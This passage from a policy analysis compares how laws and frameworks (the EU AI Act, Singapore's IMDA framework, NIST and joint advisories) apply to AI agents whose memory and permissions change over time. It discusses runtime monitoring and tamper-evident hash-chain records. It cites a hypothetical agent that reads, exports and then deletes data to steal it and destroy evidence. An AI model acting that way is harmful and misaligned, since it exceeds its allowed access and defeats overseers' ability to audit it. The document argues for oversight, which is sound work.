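| The company gives the agent a tool for reading sick-leave records | Probably, unless the original assessment covered that data |
| The company uses the rankings to choose whom to dismiss | Yes, if the assessment covered only promotions |

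The new tool and the new purpose are relatively easy to deal with, because somebody has to request them and can ask for a legal review first. The note about one region is harder to catch because it is one line of text among hundreds of harmless ones, and its effect may not appear until the next ranking is due.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This exception works like the FDA's change control plans, and agents with open-ended memory fit it poorly for the same reason.

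It is also unclear who would be responsible for the note. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, but no employee wrote the note. The supplier could say that the note came from the company's data and instructions, and the company could reply that the supplier designed the memory that stored it. A contract could settle this between the two companies but wouldn't bind the regulator.

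The transitional rules have a similar gap. They generally exempt high-risk systems already in use before the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent installed in November 2027 could behave very differently a year later because of its memories, even if its design stayed the same.

### Singapore's framework and US agent standards

Singapore's IMDA launched a guidance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to take responsibility.

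Limiting what an agent can access and do suits agents better than validating every step. A company that can't predict how an agent will prepare a report can still restrict it to reading six tables and block it from emailing anyone outside the company. This limits the possible harm however the agent prepares the report. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

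In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that standards for agents are still being written. They also point out that existing standards tend to state a goal without a method. For example, AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, directs companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but doesn't specify how. Cybersecurity agencies in the US and allied countries give more specific guidance in a joint advisory. They recommend checking policy at every tool call instead of once when the agent starts, and keeping a durable record of what the agent did and on whose authority.

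Neither the advisory nor a NIST standard is law, though a customer can require a supplier to follow either one by contract. Across all these instruments, the ones written for agents are mostly voluntary, and the binding ones were mostly written for other systems:

| Instrument | Written for agents? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No, it excludes them | No |
| UK practices on AI and cyber risk | Only in part | No |
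| FCA approach to agents | Yes | The underlying rules are, including the Consumer Duty |
| FDA change control plans | No | Optional, but a manufacturer that relies on a plan must keep to it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | No, but general law still applies |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Yes | No |

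### Are the existing principles enough?

Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that agents need good validation more than they need new principles. They see an agent system as an application whose success depends on whether the people who rely on it can confirm that it does its job. A language model is only one way to build such a system, and they expect that good validation will often let companies replace large models with smaller ones that are easier to interpret.

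This argument is appealing for the quarterly report. To validate the agent, the company would have to define revenue precisely, list the permitted sources and decide what a correct report contains. It might then find that a workflow with a small model is enough, which would leave much less to supervise. The argument is weaker for open-ended work such as research, where people use an agent because they can't specify the right result or method beforehand. Both authors work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and would benefit if companies invested more in validation.

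The opposing view is that checks on the whole system can't provide the evidence that the law requires. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action can pass a safety test, but an agent that does all three in sequence could be stealing data and then destroying the evidence. The post argues that Article 14 therefore requires a recorded decision on every consequential action, to allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. This is the post's interpretation, not the Commission's, and Article 14 itself doesn't prescribe such a record.

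The post also recommends keeping records that reveal tampering, and suggests a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 51. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash stored in every later record, and an auditor who holds a copy of the latest hash would still notice the tampering. The chain can't show whether record 50 was true when the software wrote it.

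In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that this approach starts too late, and that the first question should be why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. Wehrung also warns against treating every action as suspect, and points out that regulators don't review every keystroke of a bank's employees. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replies that banks do score every card payment automatically and send a small share to people for review. Sirkkavaara argues that without records of what the agent did, a company's account of its careful design is "governance-by-affidavit". The two eventually agree that companies need both kinds of evidence.

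The comparison with card payments is useful but too optimistic. Banks learn which payments were fraudulent because customers complain, and they can use millions of known cases to calibrate their scores. But a company rarely finds out whether an agent's unusual database query was harmful. The number of reviews is also a problem. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day with 200 tool calls each and sends 1% of the calls to a person, that person would face 2,000 reviews a day, which would take about 167 hours at five minutes each. Sirkkavaara has promoted Vaara, an open-source tool that produces such records, and so has an interest in the outcome.

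Regulators have little research to draw on for systems that change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) surveyed 262 papers relevant to validating agents and concluded that conventional tests are necessary but not sufficient. The largest group, 105 papers, evaluated behaviour, mostly with benchmarks. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system remains valid over time, which change control and monitoring are supposed to establish.

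The two sides disagree less about principles than about evidence. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that does not set policy, similarly argues that existing frameworks remain relevant but that firms need different evidence to show they are in control. Defining a purpose, testing against it and naming someone responsible are as sensible for an agent as for a credit-scoring model. But an approval from last January is poor evidence about an agent that has since gained four tables and several hundred notes.

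The amount of evidence a company needs should depend on what an action can do. For the quarterly report, the company could automatically log every query and chart without asking anyone to read the log. Before the agent sends an email outside the company, the company could record the recipient, the data the agent had opened, the rule that allowed the email and the current version of the agent's memory. An investigator could then establish what the agent was allowed to do and why, even if nobody could explain the agent's choice.
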